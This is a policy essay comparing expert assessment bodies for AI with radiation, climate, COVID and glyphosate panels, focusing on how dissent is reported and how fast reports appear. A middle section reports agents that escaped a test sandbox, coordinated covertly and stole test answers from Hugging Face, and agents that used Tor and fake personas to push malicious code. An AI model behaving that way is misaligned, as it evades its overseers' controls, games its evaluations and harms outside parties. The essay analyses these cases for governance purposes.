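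New data have also narrowed the dispute about low doses more than further readings have. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from cancer rose with dose, even when the researchers counted only doses below the level at which the French academies had begun to doubt the line. The study supports the American committee's reading, although some specialists still dispute how reliable it is at the very lowest doses.

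## How minority views are shown or lost

The radiation committees' disagreements were public because each committee wrote its own report. A single panel can also tell readers where its members disagree. If it does this well, governments have less need to pay for a second panel.

### Five ways to report a disagreement

Suppose 20 experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a particular disaster within ten years. Fourteen put it at about 5%, four at 20% and two at 60%. They could report these estimates in at least five ways.

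| Method | What the experts might write | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed wording | "The disaster is possible but improbable" | That anyone disagreed |
| Confidence level | "Unlikely (medium confidence)" | Who has doubts, and in which direction |
| Range of estimates | "Estimates run from 5% to 60%" | That most estimates are at the bottom |
| Described dispute | "Some experts think it improbable, others think it more likely than not" | How many hold each view |
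| Minority statement | The majority's text, with a page signed by the two members who chose 60% | Whether the four members at 20% agree with any of that page |

Agreed wording is the easiest for a negotiator to use, and it does little harm when the differences are small. The IPCC usually uses confidence levels. It calls an outcome "unlikely" if it puts the chance at no more than 33%, and it rates its confidence separately, based on the amount of evidence and how well that evidence agrees. Readers learn how far to trust a sentence, but "medium confidence" can mean either little evidence that everyone reads the same way or plenty of evidence that points in different directions.

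Describing a dispute better explains why people disagree. A minority statement lets dissenters explain the disagreement in their own words and gives readers a name to look up. It is also the hardest option for dissenters, because they have to contradict their colleagues in print.

None of the five shows that the experts split 14 to 4 to 2. The simplest fix would be to print those numbers, but the main AI assessments don't print such counts for their own experts.

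### Dissent in the Safety Report

The drafting rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, but give contributors less room to dissent in their own names. If Bengio can't bring the advisory panel to a consensus, he decides. The panel's nominees then see a nearly final text, and any who still disagree may have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't extend this option to the writers or the senior advisers, who may have stronger scientific objections.

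The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) has a "Differing views" page with two entries, both from the only nominee to have a note in that edition, the Irish adviser Ciarán Seoighe. He found the tone too negative, and feared that readers would think the future was bleak whatever anyone did and that policymakers would then take less notice. He also wanted later editions to examine AI's effects on education, public information and democracy, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

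Seoighe supported the project. Before publication, he said it would help governments avoid a late "scramble" to regulate, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*. The page of differing views allowed him to support the report and still object to parts of it. But his notes are only a few lines long and don't identify any passage he thought too bleak, so readers can't easily judge whether he was right.

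Neither of the two full editions since then lists such a page in its contents, although the UK government still said in July 2025 that the report could note dissenting views. Perhaps none of the nominees had a serious objection, or Bengio's team settled the objections during drafting, which is the aim of the rules. A sentence stating that nobody had asked to record a dissent would have cleared this up.

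The full editions describe disputes instead. In the 2025 edition, which the UK government published, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", without saying who disagreed about what. They sorted expert opinion on loss of control into three camps. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. The contributors did not estimate the size of any camp.

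In 2026 Bengio and colleagues explained the disagreement more fully, tracing it to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. They also explained that economists disagree about employment partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Such explanations help a minister see which new evidence would matter.

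They also cited sources for each side. On loss of control, they listed six for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. These counts don't measure how many experts hold each view, though a reader might take them that way.

### Dissent in the UN Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". The disagreement its members describe in most detail is about economic growth. Cautious forecasters expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Others expect the economy to be 5–7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The members also cite a large survey in which respondents disagreed much more about how the economy would absorb AI than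 about how fast AI would advance.

This is more informative than "economists disagree", but the figures are hard to compare. Some measure productivity and others measure total output. The survey's median forecast for the United States is 1.2% a year, which the main text calls AI's contribution to productivity. A footnote calls the same figure productivity growth, which would normally include gains unrelated to AI. A reader who compares the 1.2% with the cautious forecast of under 1% over a decade may greatly overestimate the disagreement.

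The Panel's members reveal less about disagreements among themselves. In a disclaimer, they call the report a "broad consensus" and describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". This lets a member who dislikes a paragraph truthfully say that she never endorsed it. But the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell which ones caused arguments.

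The members' short deadline left little time for formal dissents. Morse and colleagues had proposed more openness in 2025, with the UN's experts including "all credible positions" on each issue, partly because this would make it easier to agree on a single text. Any state on their proposed council could have added a footnote of dissent, and so could advisory groups from industry and civil society if they were unanimous. But the experts would have had to reach consensus on the annual report. As under the Safety Report's rules, only the people commenting on the science, not those writing it, could have dissented in a footnote.

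### An objection from outside

Critics who are not on the Panel have to publish their objections elsewhere. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized its definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design. The OECD dropped both references in 2023, and the European Union restored the reference to design in 2024. The Panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design.

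Salvaggio argues that leaving out the people who build AI makes it easier to overlook their responsibility, and that governments will then overlook it in their own policies. He blames the influence of Bengio, whose warnings focus on AI systems that act in ways their designers did not expect.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, but "erases" is too strong. The Panel's members write elsewhere that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His explanation is also a guess, since the OECD had already removed the human designers three years earlier.

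Even so, his objection is at least as specific as Seoighe's and would have fitted in a footnote. Someone on the Panel may well have raised it, because one member, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, has written about responsibility for what AI does. The report doesn't record whether anyone did, and a minister who reads only the report won't learn that the definition is contested.

### The ice that climate scientists could not agree on

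Leaving out a dispute about the size of a danger is more serious than leaving out one about a definition, which may do little damage. The best-known example is the IPCC's fourth report, published in 2007. Its summary projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The figures covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea faster and faster.

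RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the estimate for the warmest scenario. Expanding water contributed 28 cm and glaciers 12 cm. The ice sheets' mass balance subtracted 3 cm, because the IPCC expected Antarctica to gain more ice than Greenland lost. Faster ice flow had added between 0 and 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003. Even in this scenario, the IPCC assumed that the ice would speed up no further and that this rate would stay constant until the end of the century. At the middle of that range, it adds only about 3 cm.

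In September 2007, Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, objected. In *The Limits of Consensus*, he, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the search for agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from extreme ones. Long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* set out their evidence. The top of the new sea-level range was lower than in the 2001 report, even though recent observations had shown how poorly the models described ice sheets. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The 2001 summary had given a figure for its possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary on the physical science did not mention it. Oppenheimer and his co-authors presumed this was because the scientists could not agree.

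If this account is right, the IPCC left out a number because of a disagreement about how large it should be, and many readers took the remaining figures for the whole answer. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer said that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg was using the published range to argue that rising seas were no great problem. He said the IPCC had mentioned the limits of its models, but not in the same place as the numbers.

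A letter to the journal *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of these claims misleading. The criticism had some merit, because the 2007 summary did warn that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that faster flow might add 10 to 20 cm, and that scientists could not rule out larger values. Oppenheimer and his co-authors also inferred the cause of the gap from the gap itself, though poor models could have produced it even if nobody had cared about consensus.

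Later measurements suggest that the IPCC's caution extended beyond ice. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, quotes a study in which satellites measured a sea-level rise of 3.2 mm a year from 1993 to 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate. In the summers of 2007 to 2009, Arctic sea ice melted over an area about 40% larger than the average model prediction.

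In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three co-authors, including Oppenheimer, reviewed cases like these. They found that climate scientists had underestimated more often than they had exaggerated, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to scientists valuing restraint and not wanting to look alarmist. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had made a similar complaint from experience. After John Mercer warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also suspected, though he hadn't measured it, that cautious scientists found it easier to get research money.

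If scientists' habits are the cause, a second panel of scientists would probably err in the same direction. It is also unclear whether a consensus on AI would understate or overstate the risk. Oppenheimer thought the IPCC's summary was too mild, while Seoighe thought the AI report was too gloomy.

The IPCC took 14 years to find a way to show the danger within a single report. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea level in 2100 and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. In 2007 Oppenheimer and his co-authors had suggested the quicker option of short reports on single dangers such as the ice sheets, perhaps written by competing teams.

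### Two signed dissents on radiation

The US National Academies' radiation committee handled a similar dispute more openly in 1980. A draft of its report, BEIR III, had come out in May 1979 and assumed that the risk of most cancers rises in a straight line with dose. Several members objected, led by Harald Rossi, a Columbia University physicist who thought this exaggerated the danger of low doses. The Academies withdrew the draft. A smaller group of members then rewrote the cancer estimates using a compromise curve, on which risk climbs slowly at low doses and more steeply at high ones.

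The final version appeared in July 1980 with two signed dissents. Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who chaired the committee, believed the compromise understated the risk, while Rossi believed it still overstated it. The report also included estimates for all three positions. For a million people each exposed to about 100 mSv, one of the committee's two methods of projecting future deaths gave 766 extra cancer deaths under the compromise, 1,671 under the straight line, and 95 under the kind of curve Rossi preferred.

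An official could see from this that the answer varied almost eighteenfold depending on the curve used, and could read why each man had chosen his curve. The compromise figure alone would have looked far more certain. Presenting the disagreement this way meant a delay of more than a year and a public quarrel between the chairman and his committee.

The dissents did not change the committee's official estimate. Ten years later, its successor returned to the straight-line model for most cancers and put the risk roughly three times higher, closer to Radford's view. The change came from new evidence, including more years of data on deaths among the survivors and corrected radiation doses for Hiroshima. Rossi had relied partly on the old neutron estimates. Because he had explained his reasoning in print, later readers could see which part of it had failed, which a disclaimer about "broad consensus"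 would not have let them do.

### A separate venue for dissent

People who can't get their views into an official report may set up a group of their own. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government on COVID-19. In April 2020 the government still had not published the names of SAGE's members, and the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended its meetings. David King, a former government chief scientist, responded by founding Independent SAGE. The group of about a dozen experts held its first meeting on 4 May and broadcast it live.

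The government published a list of SAGE's members the same day and began to release its minutes at the end of the month. Independent SAGE may have helped bring this about, but journalists, MPs and other scientists had also been asking for it.

The new group also promoted scientific and political positions that the official advice did not. In May its members argued that 1 June was too early to reopen England's schools. In July they proposed that Britain try to eliminate the virus instead of just controlling it. They explained their reasoning at weekly public briefings, where anyone could question them. A SAGE member with these views could not have made the case as fully in a few lines of minutes.

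Independent SAGE recommended policies, which SAGE was not supposed to do. When the two groups seemed to conflict, the public couldn't easily tell whether they read the evidence differently or wanted different things, and their similar names made this harder. The groups also overlapped, because the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher belonged to Independent SAGE and took part in the official group on behaviour.

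King's group spoke for only one of the minorities. Scientists who thought the restrictions too harsh did not join it, and some of them published the Great Barrington Declaration that October. By then, people in Britain could hear from at least three camps, but they had no reliable way to find out how many scientists belonged to each.

### When a small minority looks like half the field

The main objection to giving dissenters a separate venue is that news coverage can then make a small minority look as large as the majority. If the two experts in the invented panel who put the risk at 60% left and wrote their own report, journalists would have two reports to compare, and a story that gave each equal space would make 2 people look as numerous as 18. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found something similar in American coverage of climate change between 1988 and 2002. About half the articles in their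 sample from four leading newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing warming and the view that the changes were natural. People who want to create doubt can set up a rival panel to get this kind of coverage.

Readers can misjudge how much experts agree even when they are given the numbers on each side. In experiments reported in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many members of a panel of economists took each side of a question. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the numbers, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy.

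A minority statement can cause the same problem, but the majority's text is in the same document. A separate report is easier to defend if its authors hold a wide range of views than if they came together because they agreed. The UN Panel's members and the Safety Report's writers probably do hold a wide range of views.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

Surveys can show how much support each view has. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, they estimated the chances of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion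 in losses.

If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and a 16.6% chance from competition between developers. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With practical safeguards, five were still above 10%, including power centralisation and environmental harm.

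These results let a government compare very different risks on one scale, but an average does not show how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval shows how precisely they estimated the average, not the range in which 95% of the experts' answers fell. In the invented panel of 20, the average is 13.5%, which none of the members believes. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers should be able to work out how the answers were distributed.

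The choice of questions can also hide a minority view. The survey asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but its scale of harms had no category for harm to AI. Experts found the question hard to answer, and the team left the results out of its main chart. The definition of catastrophe is another problem, because one expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of a financial crash.

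The survey is also not independent of the existing assessments. Its named authors, many of whom took part as experts, include six writers of the 2026 Safety Report and one member of the UN Panel, Aleksandra Korolova. But assessors could use its method without creating another institution. The UN Panel could hold a secret vote on each of its most disputed findings and print the result, such as 31 to 9, beside the sentence. Readers would see how large the minority was, and nobody would have to dissent by name. Saeri and colleagues needed three rounds and published in June 2026, months after the experts had answered, but forty people could vote on a dozen sentences in an afternoon.

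## How quickly an assessment can answer an urgent question

Experts may be able to vote on a text in an afternoon, but writing and checking it first can take anything from a few weeks to seven years. Much of that time goes on steps that make the text more reliable or more acceptable to governments. A minister who has to decide next month may have to use a text that has not gone through those steps.

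### What fills the time

The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce a full set of reports, and IPBES, the biodiversity platform, takes three. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why the process takes so long. Governments help choose the questions, experts write the drafts, governments and other experts comment on them, and delegates approve the summary.

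Governments that help to choose an assessment's questions are more likely to get answers they can use. Reviewers find misread studies and research that the authors overlooked. Governments that approve an assessment commit themselves to its findings, but approval does less to improve accuracy. Oweke says approval has become harder to secure at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised.

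The Safety Report keeps the outside review and does without the approval. Its first two full editions came out almost exactly a year apart.

The UN Panel also gave up much of the outside review for its preliminary report. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and presented the report on 1 July. Few outsiders could point out missing research before governments read the text. This matters more than the slips a reviewer would probably have caught, such as inconsistent dates, which do little harm. The members can fix this in the full report they plan for 2027.

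Both bodies finish their reports shortly before leaders meet, which isn't necessarily when the evidence changes. The Panel's co-chairs presented their report a few days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. The 2026 Safety Report was ready in February, in time for India's AI summit later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

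The UN Panel spent three months writing its preliminary report, which appeared 21 months after governments promised to create the panel. Anyone who wants to replace the existing bodies with a new one should count the wait as well as the writing time.

### How fast the evidence goes out of date

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Length here means the time a person would need for the task. This rate gives a rough idea of how outdated an assessment could become if it takes a long time to produce.

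Suppose the evidence in a report is three months old on the day of publication, and governments use the report until the next edition replaces it. Under a yearly cycle, the report has been out for six months on average when somebody consults it, so the evidence is nine months old. With a doubling time of seven months, task length has grown by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, since the assessors' evidence appeared. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. The same sum for other cycles gives these results:

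| Time between editions | Average age of evidence in use | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4.5 months | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| One year | 9 months | 2.4 to 4.8 times |
| Three years | 21 months | 8 to 38 times |
| Six years | 39 months | 48 to 860 times |

If the evidence in a yearly report described agents that could do an hour's work, agents would be able to do roughly two and a half to five hours' work by the time the typical reader read it. On the IPCC's timetable, they would be able to do 48 to 860 hours' work (860 hours is about five months of full-time work). The top figure assumes that the fastest rate continues for more than three years, so it is not a forecast. But even at the bottom figure, a six-year-old description of AI agents would be useless for deciding how to test them.

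Review also makes a report's evidence older. If the Safety Report's team added three months of checking to a yearly report, the average age of its evidence would rise from nine months to twelve, and the factor by which task length grows in that time would rise to between 3.3 and 8. That is a significant delay, but a much smaller one than moving from a yearly cycle to a three-year one would cause. A yearly report can therefore include some outside review, provided that nobody expects it to describe the newest models.

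All of this concerns one capability, and it doesn't measure risk. An agent that can work for twice as long is not twice as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what people let it do and how well they contain it. Some findings change little over time, such as the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A slow report can cover these well, so speed matters mostly for findings about what the latest systems can do and whether safeguards still work.

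### Ways to answer sooner

The Safety Report's team issues Key Updates between editions, and Bengio and the writers seem to decide whether to publish one. They published two in 2025. The first, on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared in October, more than eight months after the full edition, and the second followed in November. The updates shortened the wait for new evidence, but a minister who opened the Safety Report in September 2025 still found evidence from the previous winter. By Christmas, a new edition was on the way.

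The UN Panel's equivalent is the thematic brief, and its members also choose when to write one. They have issued two since July 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September. The other brief covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI, and the UN Innovation Network listed it on 20 November in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The brief finds that countries can benefit without building frontier models, and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. These findings are useful, but no emergency prompted them. The Panel uses the same format for urgent and ordinary subjects.

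Oweke writes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, but it is hard to say how much less. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states sets the rules for preparing and reviewing reports, whereas the General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel contains no rules for writing the panel's reports. Readers therefore largely have to trust that a brief has been checked.

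The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief on AI deception on 19 March 2026, warning that it could lead to a loss of control over AI systems. The Secretary-General can presumably request such a brief, and the board also takes up topics as they arise. It is unclear how long the brief took to write, but its reading list, as reproduced by the United Nations University, includes a paper dated 27 November 2025, less than four months before publication. The brief came out about two months before staff at OpenAI saw the first signs of the incident that the UN Panel later took up.

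The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act can send an alert to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel can do this on its own initiative and must give its reasons, but the Act sets no deadline. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, powers that neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report's team has. But the panel writes each alert for one regulator about one model, so alerts offer little to governments outside Europe.

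In most of these procedures, the experts decide what is urgent. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel appears to have a way for a government to ask a question and expect an answer by a set date.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The best test so far of how fast these bodies can work began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents could reach the outside world only through a program that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and stole them from its database.

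Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) by the law firm Clyde & Co. In its first account, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test but did not mention that the agents had been working together.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had shared a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on 11 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that one OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and another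 had found more evidence on 27 June.

The outside investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises with more than a thousand long transcripts. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model involved in the incident to analyse the records. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier, and gave them no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. However, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

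Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during its last visit, when it received much fuller data. An assessment finished within days may come before such data is available. Experts who finished a brief at the end of July would have had to rely on OpenAI's first account. They would have told governments about a few ingenious models but missed the cooperation among hundreds of agents, which is arguably more worrying.

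On 28 July the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluators stopped all the runs within about an hour, and the institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the programmer refused.

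The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so they had not escaped. Still, 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute's report therefore gave governments evidence that the problem was not confined to one company, which no further study of OpenAI's records could have provided.

The UN Panel's brief followed on 21 September. It was written without special access, using the two companies' disclosures, the METR and Redwood investigation, and wider research.

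| Body | Published in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | Its own systems |
| OpenAI | 21 July, full findings on 26 August | Its own models and records |
| UK AI Security Institute (separate incident) | 4 August | Its own test records, and models with some filters off |
| METR and Redwood Research | 26 August | Six days at OpenAI, with limits on dates and models |
| UN Panel | 21 September | Published accounts and research |

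The Safety Report's second edition came out five months before the breach. If its team keeps to a yearly schedule, the next edition is due in early 2027, and only a Key Update could cover such an event sooner.

### What the UN Panel's brief lost by being quick

The Panel's members released the brief unedited, which made it available in time for the leaders' meeting in New York and for a Security Council meeting on AI that Bengio attended two days later. A polished version in November would have come after both meetings.

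The haste shows in places. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, contains the same sentence twice. On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a more serious complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They noticed that the panel's members warn readers not to take words like "seek" and "try" as signs of a humanlike mind, but then write that agents "willingly took the risk" of earning no reward, for the good of the group. An outside reviewer would probably have questioned this inconsistency.

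Tucker and colleagues also object to the whole approach, because they think the members treated a company's failure to secure its tests as a mystery about the model and gave too little attention to making companies legally liable. This is partly unfair, since the Panel's press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", and the critics quote a passage of the brief on liability. But the members do focus mostly on the agents' goals and on technical controls, and a review by lawyers or security engineers might have changed the balance.

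The critics took 15 days to publish their objections. If the members had spent two weeks showing a draft to such critics, they would have missed the leaders' meeting but might have produced a better brief. They promise to post any new versions at the same address and to list the old ones. Publishing first and revising later seems sensible for an urgent subject, as long as the members do revise the text and say what they changed. However, officials who read the September version may never look at a later one.

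### Whether one fast body would have been enough

The UN Panel's brief came about seventeen weeks after the first signs at OpenAI in late May, and most of that time passed before the assessors had anything reliable to assess. Hugging Face's disclosure came after about seven weeks, and the outside investigators published nearly six weeks later. The brief followed 26 days after that, so even if the Panel's members had written it overnight, governments would have had it less than four weeks earlier.

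One body with a rapid procedure could probably have handled the assessment itself as well as several. A second group working from the same published accounts might have framed the event differently, as Tucker and colleagues would have liked, but it would have had no more evidence about what the agents did. Some of the warning had also come even earlier, at India's summit in February, where Bengio said that people would give agents credentials and internet access, and that early signs of how agents interact were "a bit concerning", according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). A government that had acted on the Safety Report then would have needed a brief less in September.

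Gathering the evidence, however, took several bodies, because each could see something the others couldn't. Hugging Face saw the attack on its own systems and made it public before OpenAI did. The outside investigators found what OpenAI's first account had left out, and the British institute supplied a case involving another company's model. Even a fast panel could not have replaced any of them if it only read published work.

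A single body might have done more if it had had full access to OpenAI in July. Jackson and Ford point out that at present the company decides who investigates and what they see. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed a step in this direction, the technology news site The Decoder reported. AI companies would log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to a deeper independent investigation. With a standing arrangement of this kind, investigators wouldn't have to negotiate access after each breach, and they might need days for what took six weeks in 2026.

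But a body that both tests models and investigates accidents can have an accident itself. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI also houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat, so it would have been poorly placed to judge its own accident. It plans to have METR carry out an independent review, which would be impossible if AISI were the only body with the necessary skills and access.

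## What happens when assessments disagree

An outside reviewer may contradict the body it reviews, leaving governments with two answers, as they have had since 2015 on glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. Two groups under the WHO had given seemingly opposite verdicts within 14 months. The WHO denied that they conflicted and called them "different, yet complementary", according to The Western Producer's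 *Glyphosate unlikely cancer causing, says UN expert*.

### Different questions about different products

IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, which toxicologists call a question of hazard. The FAO/WHO meeting asked about risk, which is how likely harm is at the doses people get from food.

The doses in animal studies can be far higher than the amounts people eat. In one experiment, male mice developed tumours after eating 1,000 mg of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. The EU's daily limit for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram, and *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Europeans' long-term intake is about 0.6% of that limit. Relative to body weight, the mice ate more than 300,000 times as much as Europeans do. So glyphosate could cause cancer in mice at that dose and still be harmless in the amounts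 found in bread. The FAO/WHO experts said something similar, as they could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses.

The difference between hazard and risk therefore explains much of the gap between the two WHO groups, but much less of the gap between IARC and EFSA, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. Tarazona and colleagues, who work for EFSA and for the German agency that drafted the EU assessment, accept that both sides define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence the same way.

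However, EFSA assessed only glyphosate, while IARC also assessed the weedkillers that contain it. Some of these include surfactants, soap-like chemicals that can be far more toxic to cells than glyphosate. IARC's approach is more useful for protecting farmers, who spray the whole mixture, while EFSA's is more useful for deciding whether to approve one ingredient.

Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, concluded after a workshop of about a hundred scientists and policy experts that neither of these differences was a main reason for the split. They attributed more of it to how each side weighed the animal experiments. Christopher Portier, the best-known critic of EFSA on glyphosate, was a co-author, so the conclusion wasn't neutral, but the details largely support it.

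### Different studies

Both bodies used the same human studies, as EFSA told Portier in a written reply, but different animal studies. Manufacturers had paid for nearly all of the animal studies, which regulators require before approving a pesticide, and had not published most of them. IARC relies only on public information, so it worked from summaries in older American and FAO/WHO reports. EFSA had the full study reports, including those for five valid studies that IARC had not considered.

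In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016), Portier, Armstrong and colleagues disputed the idea that EFSA reached a different answer from IARC because it had more evidence. From what the EU had released about the extra studies, the 94 scientists argued that these strengthened IARC's case, since two reported more kidney tumours in mice at higher doses and two reported more lymphomas. The EU's assessors had rejected one of the kidney studies because the mice had probably caught a virus, and they thought the others showed no consistent pattern.

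Portier and colleagues also complained that the EU report blacked out most of its references and did not name its authors, whereas IARC listed its authors, their sources and conflicts of interest. Outsiders could check IARC's reasoning more easily, but EFSA's assessors had seen more of the data.

### Four tumours in 200 mice

The two sides also drew different conclusions from the same studies. The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Several case–control studies, which compare the histories of people with and without a disease, found more of it among glyphosate users. A large American study that followed farmers over time found no clear increase. EFSA's experts gave more weight to the second kind of study. Portier and colleagues replied that it included only 92 cases and had followed a typical farmer for under seven years, which may be too short for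 a cancer to appear.

Tarazona and colleagues give the figures for the experiment that shows the dispute about the animal studies most clearly. Four groups of 50 male mice received 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 mg per kilogram a day. Four mice in the highest-dose group developed a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did.

One way to check for a chance result is to compare the top group with the untreated mice. If four cancers fell at random among those 100 mice, the chance that all four would be in the top group is (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or about 6%. This just misses the usual 5% cut-off. The alternative is a trend test, which uses all four groups. If the cancers fell at random among 200 mice, the chance that all four would be in the top group is only about 0.4%. (Both sums ignore differences in how long the mice lived.)

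IARC relied on the trend. The EU's assessors gave it little weight because the simpler comparison had shown no significant difference and four cases in 50 was within the range they accepted for untreated mice. They also cited another experiment in which mice ate almost five times as much and none of the 49 in the top group developed this cancer. Portier and colleagues answered that the EU's own guidance recommends trend tests, and that the assessors' figures for untreated mice came partly from the wrong strains and years.

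Both positions are reasonable. Enough tests on enough kinds of tumour will produce some trends by chance, so it makes sense to check whether those trends recur in other experiments. But an assessor who demands that a result pass every check will miss some real dangers. One of EFSA's experts took the minority view on the animal evidence. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, told the Science Media Centre that the right level of precaution depends on value judgements and is not a scientific question.

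Regulators are not always more lenient than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared pesticides that both the EU and IARC had rated and found that 29 had equivalent ratings, while the EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11. (They give the total as 53, although these figures add up to 54.) The glyphosate disagreement became famous partly because so much money depended on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

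### How people used the findings

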